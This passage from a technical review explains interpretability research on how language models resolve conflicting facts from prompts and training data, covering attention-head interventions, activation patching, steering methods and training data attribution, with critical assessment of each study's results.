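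Negative contributions are also easy to misread. The graphs often contained late features that lowered the probability of a token just when the model was likely to produce it, including one for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence. An auditor who finds one that lowers the probability of "Uk" should not assume that the model also stores a claim about Ohfgrgr.

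### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

The same study examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some factual questions and declines others. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it couldn't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him.

The graphs suggest that declining is the default. The conversation format activates features that promote refusing to answer, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated these features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

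Some interventions did not work as expected. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a person but can't recall the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

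For an audit, this means that a confident answer may reflect a familiar name rather than a stored claim about the question. Conversely, a chat model that declined to say where Cavalli studied could still store one university or both, with the refusal features preventing it from answering. An auditor could check by giving the model plain text to complete, as in the original experiment, or by suppressing those features. After a strong intervention, the auditor would need to test unknown names as a control, since the Batkin experiment shows that the model may invent an answer.

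Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Factual recall is particularly difficult to explain with the graphs because they take attention patterns as given. A graph may show that information about Cavalli reached the word "of" and promoted "Uk", but not why the heads attended to his name.

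## When the prompt contradicts the model's memory, 2023 to 2025

The experiments on recall mostly followed one answer through the network, but a contradiction involves two competing claims. Researchers first studied such claims by putting one of them in the prompt, which creates a context-memory conflict. They wrote the false claim themselves, so they knew which tokens carried it, and they could run the model again without it to check that the model stored the true one. Conflicts between two claims stored in the weights are harder to study, because researchers must either train a model for the purpose, as with the Cavalli biographies, or find out what an existing model's training documents said.

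### Copying against recall

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can recall "Apple" from its weights or copy "Google" from the first sentence. Copying relies on attention heads called induction heads. When text repeats, these heads find the token that came next the first time and raise its logit.

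The researchers built 10,000 such prompts from the CounterFact dataset and ran them through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the larger Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 Small favored the prompt's answer in 96% of cases and Pythia in about 70%. To see which components decided the outcome, they applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last position and calculated

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{prompt's answer}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{stored answer})$$

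In GPT-2 Small, $\Delta$ was close to zero in the first five layers. After that, most layers pushed toward the prompt's answer, and attention contributed more than the MLP layers.

Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the total push in the other direction, toward "Apple". They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple" from "iPhone", and they added less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers. An auditor who ranked heads by $\Delta$ could therefore mistake them for the place where the model stores the claim about Apple.

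Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, which strengthened the suppression. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values on a prompt, but the share of cases in which the stored answer won rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three values raised that share from 30% to 50%.

### A reproduction and its limits

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to include only facts that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them, but GPT-2 Small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Nearly half therefore did not clearly conflict with a stored claim. The main results held after the researchers filtered the data properly, and the same intervention raised GPT-2 Small's share of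 stored answers from 5% to 46%.

The results generalized poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, where only one head strongly promoted the prompt's answer. Disabling that head, or strengthening the two heads that most promoted the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether more heads are involved in this model or the logit lens fails to find the important ones.

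The prompt's wording affected the answer about as much as the intervention did. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 Small gave the stored answer in 49.8% of cases without any change to its attention. With the intervention added, the model gave the prompt's answer in fewer cases, 175 of 4,329, but in about 1,400 it gave neither answer. This fits the finding that the two heads suppress copying, since lowering the logit of "Google" doesn't ensure that the model outputs "Apple".

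The choice of topics also skewed the results. More than half of the prompts in the GPT-2 Small dataset concerned vehicles or computers, and many of those product names contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator". Ortu and colleagues had found early signs of the stored answer at the subject's name, but Dotsinski and colleagues found little sign of it there in topics without such names. The intervention made the stored answer win more often than the prompt's answer in only three categories, all related to technology or vehicles.

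### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that specialize in either the prompt or the model's memory. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as Rome for France, and then asked for the capital. They kept only countries whose capitals the model named correctly without the false statement.

Researchers blocked attention from the last position in GPT-2 XL to different parts of the prompt. As in the earlier experiments on recall, information about the question reached the last position in earlier layers than the answer did. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore supplied both a wrong answer to copy and a name, "France", from which the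 model could recall the right one.

Jin and colleagues call heads that support the stored answer memory heads and heads that support the prompt's answer context heads. They proposed a method called PH3 to find and disable them. To score a head's support for "Rome", it takes three steps:

1. Run the prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run a corrupted version in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome".
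3. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed to its saved output, except the one being tested, which receives its output from the corrupted run.

The score is the amount by which the substitution reduces the lead of "Rome" over "Paris":

$$S_{\text{context}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})) - (\tilde{P}(\text{Rome}) - \tilde{P}(\text{Paris}))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability in the original run and $\tilde{P}$ the probability after the substitution. If the lead falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the head scores 0.3 and supports the prompt's answer. If it rises to 0.7, the head scores −0.2 and works against that answer. To make the model rely more on the prompt, PH3 sets the outputs of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. To make it rely more on memory, PH3 replaces "France" with the placeholder, scores support for "Paris" instead, and again zeroes the heads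 with the most negative scores. Zeroing about 5% of heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. When used to favor the prompt instead, it raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. In GPT-2 XL, PH3 raised stored answers from 59.2% to 97.9%, while instructing the model to ignore the context had the opposite effect, reducing them to 12.5%.

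Jin and colleagues call the heads universal because those selected on capitals also worked for other relations. But the effect was often much weaker. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They also left open how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false context becomes more persuasive. They asked models each question without a conflict, after one false sentence, and after a paragraph that elaborated on the falsehood, such as one describing Beijing as the heart of France.

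The first experiment removed whole attention or MLP layers from a small, 26-layer Gemma model. Removing almost any of them made the right capital less probable when there was no conflict, but more probable after the persuasive paragraph. Removal consistently favored the stored answer for only six attention layers and one MLP layer.

Individual heads could also switch between favoring the prompt's answer and favoring the answer from the model's memory. The table shows how the probability of the prompt's answer changed after the researchers removed each of four influential heads.

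| Head removed | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contains one false sentence, all four heads behave like memory heads, because removing them strengthens the prompt's answer. When it contains the paragraph instead, the last two behave like context heads. The order of statements within a prompt also mattered in a smaller experiment by Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (*How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, 2025). They put a true and a false statement in the same prompt and found stronger patching effects in Llama-3.2-1B when the false one came first, though they used only two examples.

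Li and colleagues call this overlap of roles a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. They show how it can arise in a simplified transformer with two layers of one head each. The second head attends to the token it could copy with strength $C_1$ and to the subject with strength $C_2$. It then promotes the copied token with strength $C_3$ and the subject's stored answer with strength $C_4$. The model gives the stored answer if

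$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and copies otherwise. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are equal, for example, the comparison depends only on where the head attends more strongly. The same head supports both answers, and the researchers prove that, under further simplifying assumptions, ordinary training on both tasks can produce such a head.

Removing many of the top-ranked attention heads can also work less well than removing a few, because heads depend on each other's outputs. After a persuasive paragraph, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the top head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

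### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JUICE (Just Run Twice) to steer a model despite these interactions. The user chooses whether the model should follow the stored answer or the prompt, and the method then works as follows:

1. **Score the heads.** Multiply each head's output by several positive and negative factors, one head at a time, and measure the change in the probability of the wanted answer. The researchers used only four examples, covering different types of conflict.
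2. **Select two sets.** Discard heads that hurt the wanted answer in any type of conflict. From the rest, keep the five or ten that help most when strengthened and the five or ten that help most when reversed.
3. **Run the model once.** Leave the model unchanged and save the outputs of the selected heads.
4. **Run it again.** Add a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's new output.

The update in the second run is

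$$H_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{second run}} + \beta\, H_{\text{first run}}$$

where $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to counteract. The researchers chose its values on a separate validation set.

The first run matters because changing an early head can alter what a later head does. Suppose the wanted answer is "Paris", and head B initially copies "Beijing" with help from an earlier head A. Once the intervention cancels A, B can no longer copy "Beijing" and recalls "Paris" instead.

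| Output of head B | Added to logit of "Beijing" | Added to logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 | 0 |
| Second run, after canceling A | 0 | 2 |
| Second run, with B set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Second run, minus B's first output (JUICE) | −3 | 2 |

Setting B to zero removes its new support for "Paris". JUICE subtracts the copying that B did in the first run and leaves the new support in place. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in their simplified transformer.

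They also compared JUICE with PH3 and with a version that scales the same heads in a single run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the aim was to follow memory, averaged over six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
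| Gemma, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, single run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, JUICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

In both models, JUICE brought accuracy close to or above the unchanged model's accuracy without a conflict. Although the researchers selected the heads using only facts about capitals, the method transferred well to other facts. JUICE also worked in the other direction, raising Llama 3's average accuracy from 43.4% to 66.8% on five datasets where the desired answer was the one in the prompt.

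The gains varied. In Phi-2, JUICE reached only 50.2% after the persuasive paragraph, compared with zero for the unchanged model. Rewording the prompts reduced Llama 3's accuracy under both kinds of conflict from about 84% to about 71%.

These results weaken the idea that memory heads and context heads are separate, but don't refute it. JUICE itself depends on finding heads whose effects stay consistent across several types of conflict, and a few such heads were enough to steer the models. Many other heads change roles with the input, so an auditor who labels one a memory head should also report the prompts on which the label is based.

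### Why two stored claims are a different problem

Much of this machinery doesn't apply to an intra-memory conflict, because the prompt contains neither of the conflicting answers. The prompt "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" doesn't include Ukopnwm or Ohfgrgr, so an induction head can't copy either one, and Ortu and colleagues' intervention can't strengthen attention to a false answer. PH3 would have no false answer to replace with a placeholder, and replacing Cavalli's name would disrupt the recall of both universities.

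Two recall processes therefore compete, both starting from the same name and possibly using the same heads. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude such conflicts from their study, but JUICE could in principle be applied to them, since it needs only two competing answers.

Putting both the true and the false claim in the prompt would not make the model answer from memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both the true and the false capital of a country, it chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but in those cases it copied the capital from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name.

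## When the training data contradict each other, 2024 to 2026

Several years of web text will contain conflicting versions of many facts. An old page may name a prime minister who has since been replaced, or two biographies may give different birthplaces for a singer. A model that learns both versions has an intra-memory conflict. Researchers first studied these conflicts by comparing a model's answers to different kinds of question. In 2026 they began to intervene inside models they had trained on contradictory texts.

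### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

Training corpora are too large, and often too secret, to search for every contradiction, so Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, used the edit histories of Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. They treated 2,500 facts with no recorded edits as static and 2,495 facts with at least two edits as temporal. Another 694 questions cover disputable facts, drawn from articles on controversial subjects where one editor changed a word and another changed it back. They filtered out likely vandalism and synonyms, had a language model write these questions, and then checked them by hand.

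They expected competing versions of a fact to make a model's answers more varied. To measure the variety, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(g_v \mid x)$$

Here $V$ is the number of groups and $p(g_v \mid x)$ is the combined probability of the sampled answers in group $v$. The table gives the averages for three models of about 7 billion parameters.

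| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more internal conflict on facts that change or divide opinion, but these figures give little support for that. Llama-2's answers were slightly less varied for temporal facts than for static ones, and Qwen2's were no more varied for disputable facts. The entropy values, between 10 and 19, must largely reflect how improbable each exact wording is, because ten equally likely answers whose probabilities added up to 1 would have an entropy of only ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that answers in long sentences will therefore score high on any question.

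The researchers also gave the models a Wikipedia passage with each question, either unchanged or with the answer replaced by a similar name. A passage about *The Shining*, for example, could name another filmmaker instead of Stanley Kubrick as the screenwriter. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of static cases, compared with 61% of temporal and 64% of disputable ones. Mistral and Qwen2 also switched least often on temporal facts. In Llama-2, the number of edits correlated at −0.27 with how far the passage shifted the model's answers, while semantic entropy had almost no correlation with that shift.

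Marjanović and colleagues infer that giving a model current documents may work worst for the facts that change most. A 2026 keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, repeats this finding. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), Dey, Ounis and colleagues reproduced the finding and extended it to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but they question the data behind it.

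Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had only the minimum of two edits. Some of the questions ask who directed a film, and that answer doesn't change, so the edits may have just corrected the entry. The result was reversed on MuLan, a dataset that selects temporal facts by relations that do change. Llama 2 Chat gave the passage's answer for 80% of changing facts and 70% of fixed facts with a single answer. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether a passage can reliably settle such conflicts.

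They also fixed an error in the original code, which had compared some answers with the wrong name. This raised Llama-2's measured accuracy on static questions without a passage from 13% to 23%. Even so, the model had probably not stored most of the answers. If so, many of its switches must have happened when it took an answer it didn't know from the passage and had no stored claim to give up. Neither varied answers nor resistance to a passage is enough to show that a model stores two conflicting claims.

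### Style, spelling and agreement between sources

To study which of two stored claims wins, researchers need to control what the model learned. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. Every person had one set of details in, say, newspaper style and a different set in the style of a novel, with five biographies in each style. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on all of them and then compared the probabilities of short, plain statements of the two claims:

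$$Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p(s_A) > p(s_B)\big]$$

This preference score is the share of test cases in which the model gives the claim from style A a higher probability than the claim from style B. A score of 50% means the model has no preference.

| Style A against style B | All details | University only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 57.2% |
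| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% | 54.4% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 55.5% |

If Cavalli's Ukopnwm biography were a newspaper article and his Ohfgrgr biography a passage from a novel, the model would therefore be more likely to favor Ukopnwm, but it would still favor Ohfgrgr in more than a third of such cases. The model preferred the newspaper claims even when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the result doesn't depend on the training and test styles matching. Preferences varied between models, and within the Pythia family the preference for newspapers grew with model size. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media in 77% of cases but good spelling in only 53%.

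Li and colleagues suspect that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. They tested this with invented newspapers, whose names the model had not seen in earlier training. For one group of people, two sources contradicted each other, and additional biographies in a neutral style supported one source or the other. For a second group, each source supplied one biography, and no other text supported either.

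When the neutral biographies were split evenly, the model had almost no preference between the sources. When most of them agreed with one source, the model also favored that source's claims about the second group. So the number of texts supporting a source's claims about some people can affect whether the model favors its claims about others. An auditor who counted one document for Ukopnwm and one for Ohfgrgr would miss this effect.

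Evidence on the effect of how often a claim itself occurs is less direct. Marjanović and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for how often a subject occurs in the training data, and found that they correlated only weakly (0.10) with the effect of a passage. Kang and Choi found that models prefer words that often occur together, which also suggests that repetition matters. But neither result shows how many more documents it would take for Ohfgrgr to overtake Ukopnwm.

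### Training one model with the conflict and one without

Pham and colleagues built SynWikiBio to find out where in the network two contradictory claims compete. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a biography of each. For the first 1,000, they added a second biography that changed either the university and subject or the company and its city. They trained a mixed model on all 3,000 biographies and a clean model on only the original 2,000.

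Each of Cavalli's universities occurs in one biography, and the two texts are identical up to the university's name. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore give "Uk" and "Oh" equal probabilities, but the probabilities of rival answers in GPT-2 XL differed by 27 percentage points on average. Style can't explain Cavalli's case, because both of his biographies use the same template. Pham and colleagues did not investigate what determines which claim the model favors for a particular person.

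They first used the logit lens to follow the competition from layer to layer. One sign of it is the entropy of the lens's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

A 60% to 40% probability split between two universities has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.29 bits for a 95% to 5% split. In GPT-2 XL, entropy with and without a conflict diverged at about layer 40 of 48. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that competing claims make the model less confident in its later layers. The competition may begin before layer 40, where the lens first reveals it.

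The lens also showed that the probabilities of both answers changed more after the attention heads added their output than after the MLP layers added theirs. The researchers therefore intervened only on attention.

### Patching from another person and from another model

Ordinary activation patching needs a second prompt. To push Cavalli's answer toward "Uk", the researchers could take an attention layer's output from the biography of another person who attended Ukopnwm and insert it while the model processes Cavalli's biography. The inserted activation would carry information about the other person's name, birth date and birthplace as well as the university. Pham and colleagues think these differences add noise, which may be why patching sometimes made the intended answer less probable.

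The effects in GPT-2 XL were largest at layer 44. Before patching, the answer from the original biography led the competing answer by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

| Activation inserted at layer 44 | Average lead of the original answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 points |
| From a run that supports the original answer | 7.3 points |
| From a run that supports the conflicting answer | −3.8 points |

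Layer 44 also had the largest effect in both reworded prompts with reported layer-by-layer results, which suggests that its role doesn't depend on one template. But the average shift was only about 5.5 points, while one answer typically led the other by 27. Patching one layer would therefore change the model's answer only for people for whom the two claims were already close or the shift was unusually large.

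Cross-model activation patching (CMAP) removes the second person. The auditor gives the same prompt $x$ to both models and replaces the output $a$ of one component $c$ in the mixed model with its output in the clean model:

$$a^{c}_{\text{mix}}(x) \leftarrow a^{c}_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

The rest of the mixed model then runs normally. The prompt is identical, so any difference between the two activations must come from the weights. CMAP therefore tests for an intra-memory conflict more directly than a comparison between two people does.

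The comparison is still not perfectly controlled. The mixed model learned 1,000 additional biographies, including Cavalli's, and any of them could have changed how the component works. Because the two models were trained separately, they may also represent the same information in different coordinates. The clean model learned only the original biographies, so patching from it can push Cavalli toward Ukopnwm but not toward Ohfgrgr. To test both directions, an auditor would need a separate model trained only on the conflicting biographies.

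In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, ordinary patching flipped GPT-2 XL's answer to the intended one in a minority of cases, usually 10 to 20% for universities and 5 to 15% for companies. CMAP raised the best result for companies from 17% to 27% but made little difference for universities. In Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 36 layers, ordinary patching succeeded in up to 70% of cases.

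At layer 33 of Qwen3-4B, however, CMAP reduced the success rate for universities from 70% to 50%. Pham and colleagues suggest that something in the clean model's activation disrupted the component's normal behavior, but leave the cause for future work. The drop at the most influential layer is evidence that CMAP is not simply a cleaner form of patching.

### What the revised version added

In the January version, Pham and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on invented biographies and patched whole attention layers. They later added two models, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, and a set of conflicts drawn from DynamicQA. They also intervened on individual attention heads and searched for a circuit that handles all conflicts. They had first presented CMAP as a promising alternative to ordinary patching, but in the revised abstract they stressed how much less effective the interventions were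 on real-world facts.

For whole layers, the steering success rate of CMAP varied widely between the four models.

| Conflicts | Highest rate among the four models | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 66.5% | 21.4% |
| DynamicQA | 42.5% | 14.1% |

The lowest and highest steering success rates on DynamicQA were each about two-thirds of the corresponding rates on the biographies. In all four models, the conflicts often arose and were resolved in the final layers, so their location generalized better than the ability to steer the models.

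Intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on whole layers. One likely reason is that heads in the same layer may push the output in different directions, so replacing the whole layer's output also replaces the contributions of heads that support the intended answer.

The researchers then filtered the heads for those that support only one of the competing answers. These heads were far more common for the invented biographies than for DynamicQA, which helps explain the gap in steering.

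| Head's normal contribution | Added by amplification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to "Uk", 0 to "Oh" | 1.6 to "Uk" | "Uk" leads by 0.6 |
| 0.4 to "Uk", 0.4 to "Oh" | 1.6 to each | "Oh" still leads by 1 |

Amplifying the specialized head changes which university the model names, but amplifying the head that supports both universities does not. The second head may still be just as important for recalling Cavalli's education.

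The same example shows why being able to change an answer is weaker evidence than explaining what caused it. In the normal run, the specialized head pushed toward "Uk" but the model answered "Oh", so the head did not help produce that answer. But amplifying the head fivefold flips the answer. Pham and colleagues amplified heads by this factor, as Ortu and colleagues had amplified attention to a word in the prompt. To show that a head normally causes an answer, an auditor would also have to remove the head, or restore its activation at normal strength, and allow for later layers that compensate.

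### How real the real-world conflicts are

Pham and colleagues trained the "real-world" conflicts into the models, using passages in which a substitute had replaced the real answer. A model might thus learn a false screenwriter for *The Shining*, just as it learned Ohfgrgr for Cavalli. The name "real-world" describes the subjects and questions in DynamicQA. Pham and colleagues did not search the original models for contradictions left over from pretraining.

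Cavalli's two universities were both new to the model and appeared equally often, whereas Kubrick's name may have appeared in many pretraining documents before the researchers introduced a rival. One claim could therefore be old and widely distributed in the weights while the other was recent. This may be why specialized heads were harder to find, but the study can't separate the effect of a claim's age from the effects of its frequency or the kind of fact involved.

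The scoring could also explain part of the gap. For the invented universities, an intervention only has to change the first token, but the researchers scored real facts by whole names, so patching might produce the right first token and still fail to complete the name. Dey and colleagues' doubts about DynamicQA's temporal category matter less here, because the substituted passage creates a conflict whether or not the fact ever changed.

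The result is still a useful warning about synthetic tests. With invented biographies, researchers know exactly what the model learned, but a method that works in two-thirds of those cases may do considerably worse on real subjects. Conflicts that arose during pretraining could be even harder.

### What attention patching can and cannot locate

Pham and colleagues patched attention at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the university. In the three-stage account of recall, extraction happens at this position. The late attention layers could therefore be where "Uk" and "Oh" reach the output and compete, while MLP layers at "Cavalli" store the claims. The late heads may also store part of the claims, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

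The researchers left out the MLP layers, which makes this harder to settle. They did so because attention changed the answers' probabilities more in the lens readings, but those readings measure direct effects at one position. An MLP layer at Cavalli's name could supply both universities and still have no direct effect on the next token at "of". A natural next experiment would be to patch the MLP outputs at his name from the clean model into the mixed one.

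Pham and colleagues found no evidence of a universal circuit for handling conflicts and suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing claims. That is plausible, since there is no obvious reason for a model to store Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr together when it learns them from separate documents. It also fits the tendency of Qwen3-4B and GPT-2 XL to respond differently for universities and companies. But the same limits apply here. Interventions on attention alone can't rule out a shared mechanism in the MLP layers, so the evidence against one is weak.

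The need for a clean twin is a more practical obstacle. Training one was feasible because the biographies were few and the researchers knew which ones conflicted. To build a twin of a released model, an auditor would need the training data, a way to find every document containing the conflicting claim, and the resources to train the model again. A developer could try a checkpoint saved before training reached the conflicting document, but that checkpoint would also lack everything the model learned afterwards.

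### Outdated answers in released models

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (June 2026) avoided the need for a twin by adding a date to the prompt. They studied 8,746 changes of officeholder recorded in Wikidata, such as a new head of state, chief executive or head coach. For each change, they asked four models a "Who is" question about the post, then repeated it with an opening such as "As of 2023". Unlike Pham and colleagues, they did no additional training, so any conflict came from the models' original data.

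They count a case as a conflict when the older name is more probable without the date and the newer name is clearly more probable with it:

$$P(\text{old} \mid q) > P(\text{new} \mid q), \qquad P(\text{new} \mid q, \text{date}) \gg P(\text{old} \mid q, \text{date})$$

The newer name must also have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token in the dated prompt, or a probability of about 5% per token. This helps distinguish a newer claim that loses to an older one from a claim the model never stored.

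All four models gave the older name a higher probability in 53 to 54% of cases. But among the cases that met the 5% requirement, only 4.1 to 10.3% qualified as conflicts. Most outdated answers therefore don't show that the model stores the newer claim, and an auditor shouldn't assume that rewording the question will make the model state it.

For the conflicts they did find, the researchers compared several ways of moving the model to the newer name. One was a short date prefix. Another was to copy the residual stream at the last token from the dated run into the undated one. They also calculated the average change $\Delta$ that the date made to the residual stream and added a multiple of it to the undated run:

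$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}_q\big[h_l(q, \text{date}) - h_l(q)\big], \qquad h'_l(q) = h_l(q) + \alpha\,\Delta$$

The control replaced $\Delta$ with a random direction of the same length. The table gives the share of known conflicts in which each method made the newer name more probable than the older one.

| Model | Date prefix | Patching at the best layer | Adding $\Delta$ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
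| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

Patching worked much more often here than in most of Pham and colleagues' experiments, but it also replaced much more. Pham and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, whereas Hossain and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream at the last token, including everything the model had computed there by that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching worked best at the last of the 32 layers. At that depth, the dated run's next token is essentially determined, so copying the vector from that run will transfer the token regardless of where the model stores the two names.

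The $\Delta$ experiments give another reason to be cautious about inferring location from patching. Adding $\Delta$ at layer 2 or 3, where patching changed almost no answers, worked at least as well on new test cases as adding it at the best patching layer. In Mistral it worked significantly better, succeeding in 45% of cases compared with 32%. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between where tracing locates facts and where editing them works best.

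In the control, random directions flipped 18 to 31% of the answers, and $\Delta$ did only five points better than random in Mistral. CMAP's lowest success rates, 21.4% on the invented biographies and 14.1% on DynamicQA, are within or below that range. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Hossain and colleagues compare only two candidate names, while Pham and colleagues require the intended answer to become the model's top choice. But some conflicts are evidently so close that almost any disturbance will flip them, so an auditor needs a random control before treating a modest success rate as evidence about a component.

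When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the models often produced a definition or other text that named no one, and no intervention consistently produced the newer officeholder's name. Their percentages therefore measure a change in relative probability, which may not correct the answer a model gives.

Dates can reconcile conflicting claims about who led a country, but not biographies that disagree about where Cavalli studied. Two people may both have led a country at different times, so a model that stores both names with their dates contains no contradiction, and its only error is not giving the current one. For Cavalli, an auditor could try naming a source in the prompt, since Li and colleagues found that models can learn to associate claims with their sources, but neither study tested this.

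Hossain and colleagues suspect that the models favor older names partly because those names occurred more often in training, though they did not count occurrences. The share of conflicts was highest in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the four models, and lowest in the smallest. The models also differ in training data and cutoff date, so this doesn't show that size caused the difference. Results from models of up to 8 billion parameters may also not extend to much larger ones.

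Conflicts found in one model were a poor guide to those in another, so an auditor would have to repeat the search for every model. Of the 1,287 cases that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared only 38 despite having the same architecture and training data.

Hossain and colleagues tried to automate that search by training a linear probe to recognize conflicts from the undated prompt alone. On people and organizations absent from its training set, the probe scored 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its most permissive setting, it detected 3% to 23% of the conflicts. Comparing a dated prompt with an undated one works better, but the auditor has to know both names in advance.

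## Tracing an answer back to training documents, 2022 to 2026

Activation patching can identify a layer or attention head that pushes a model toward "Uk", but not the document the model learned about Ukopnwm from. Training data attribution tries to find that document by ranking training documents by how responsible they are for an output. An auditor has to decide whether "responsible" means that a document states the claim, as Cavalli's Ukopnwm biography does, or that it is influential, meaning that the model would answer differently if it had trained without it.

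Stating a claim and affecting the model's answer are separate properties of a document. If fifty web pages said that Cavalli went to Ukopnwm, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. But removing biographies that never mention Cavalli might change the model's answer about him, just as neutral biographies of other people affected which invented newspaper a model favored.

### Influence functions

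The direct way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers. For the model that learned all 3,000 biographies in SynWikiBio, testing every document this way would take 3,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. The influence of a training document $z$ on a query $q$, which consists of a prompt and an answer, is

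$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

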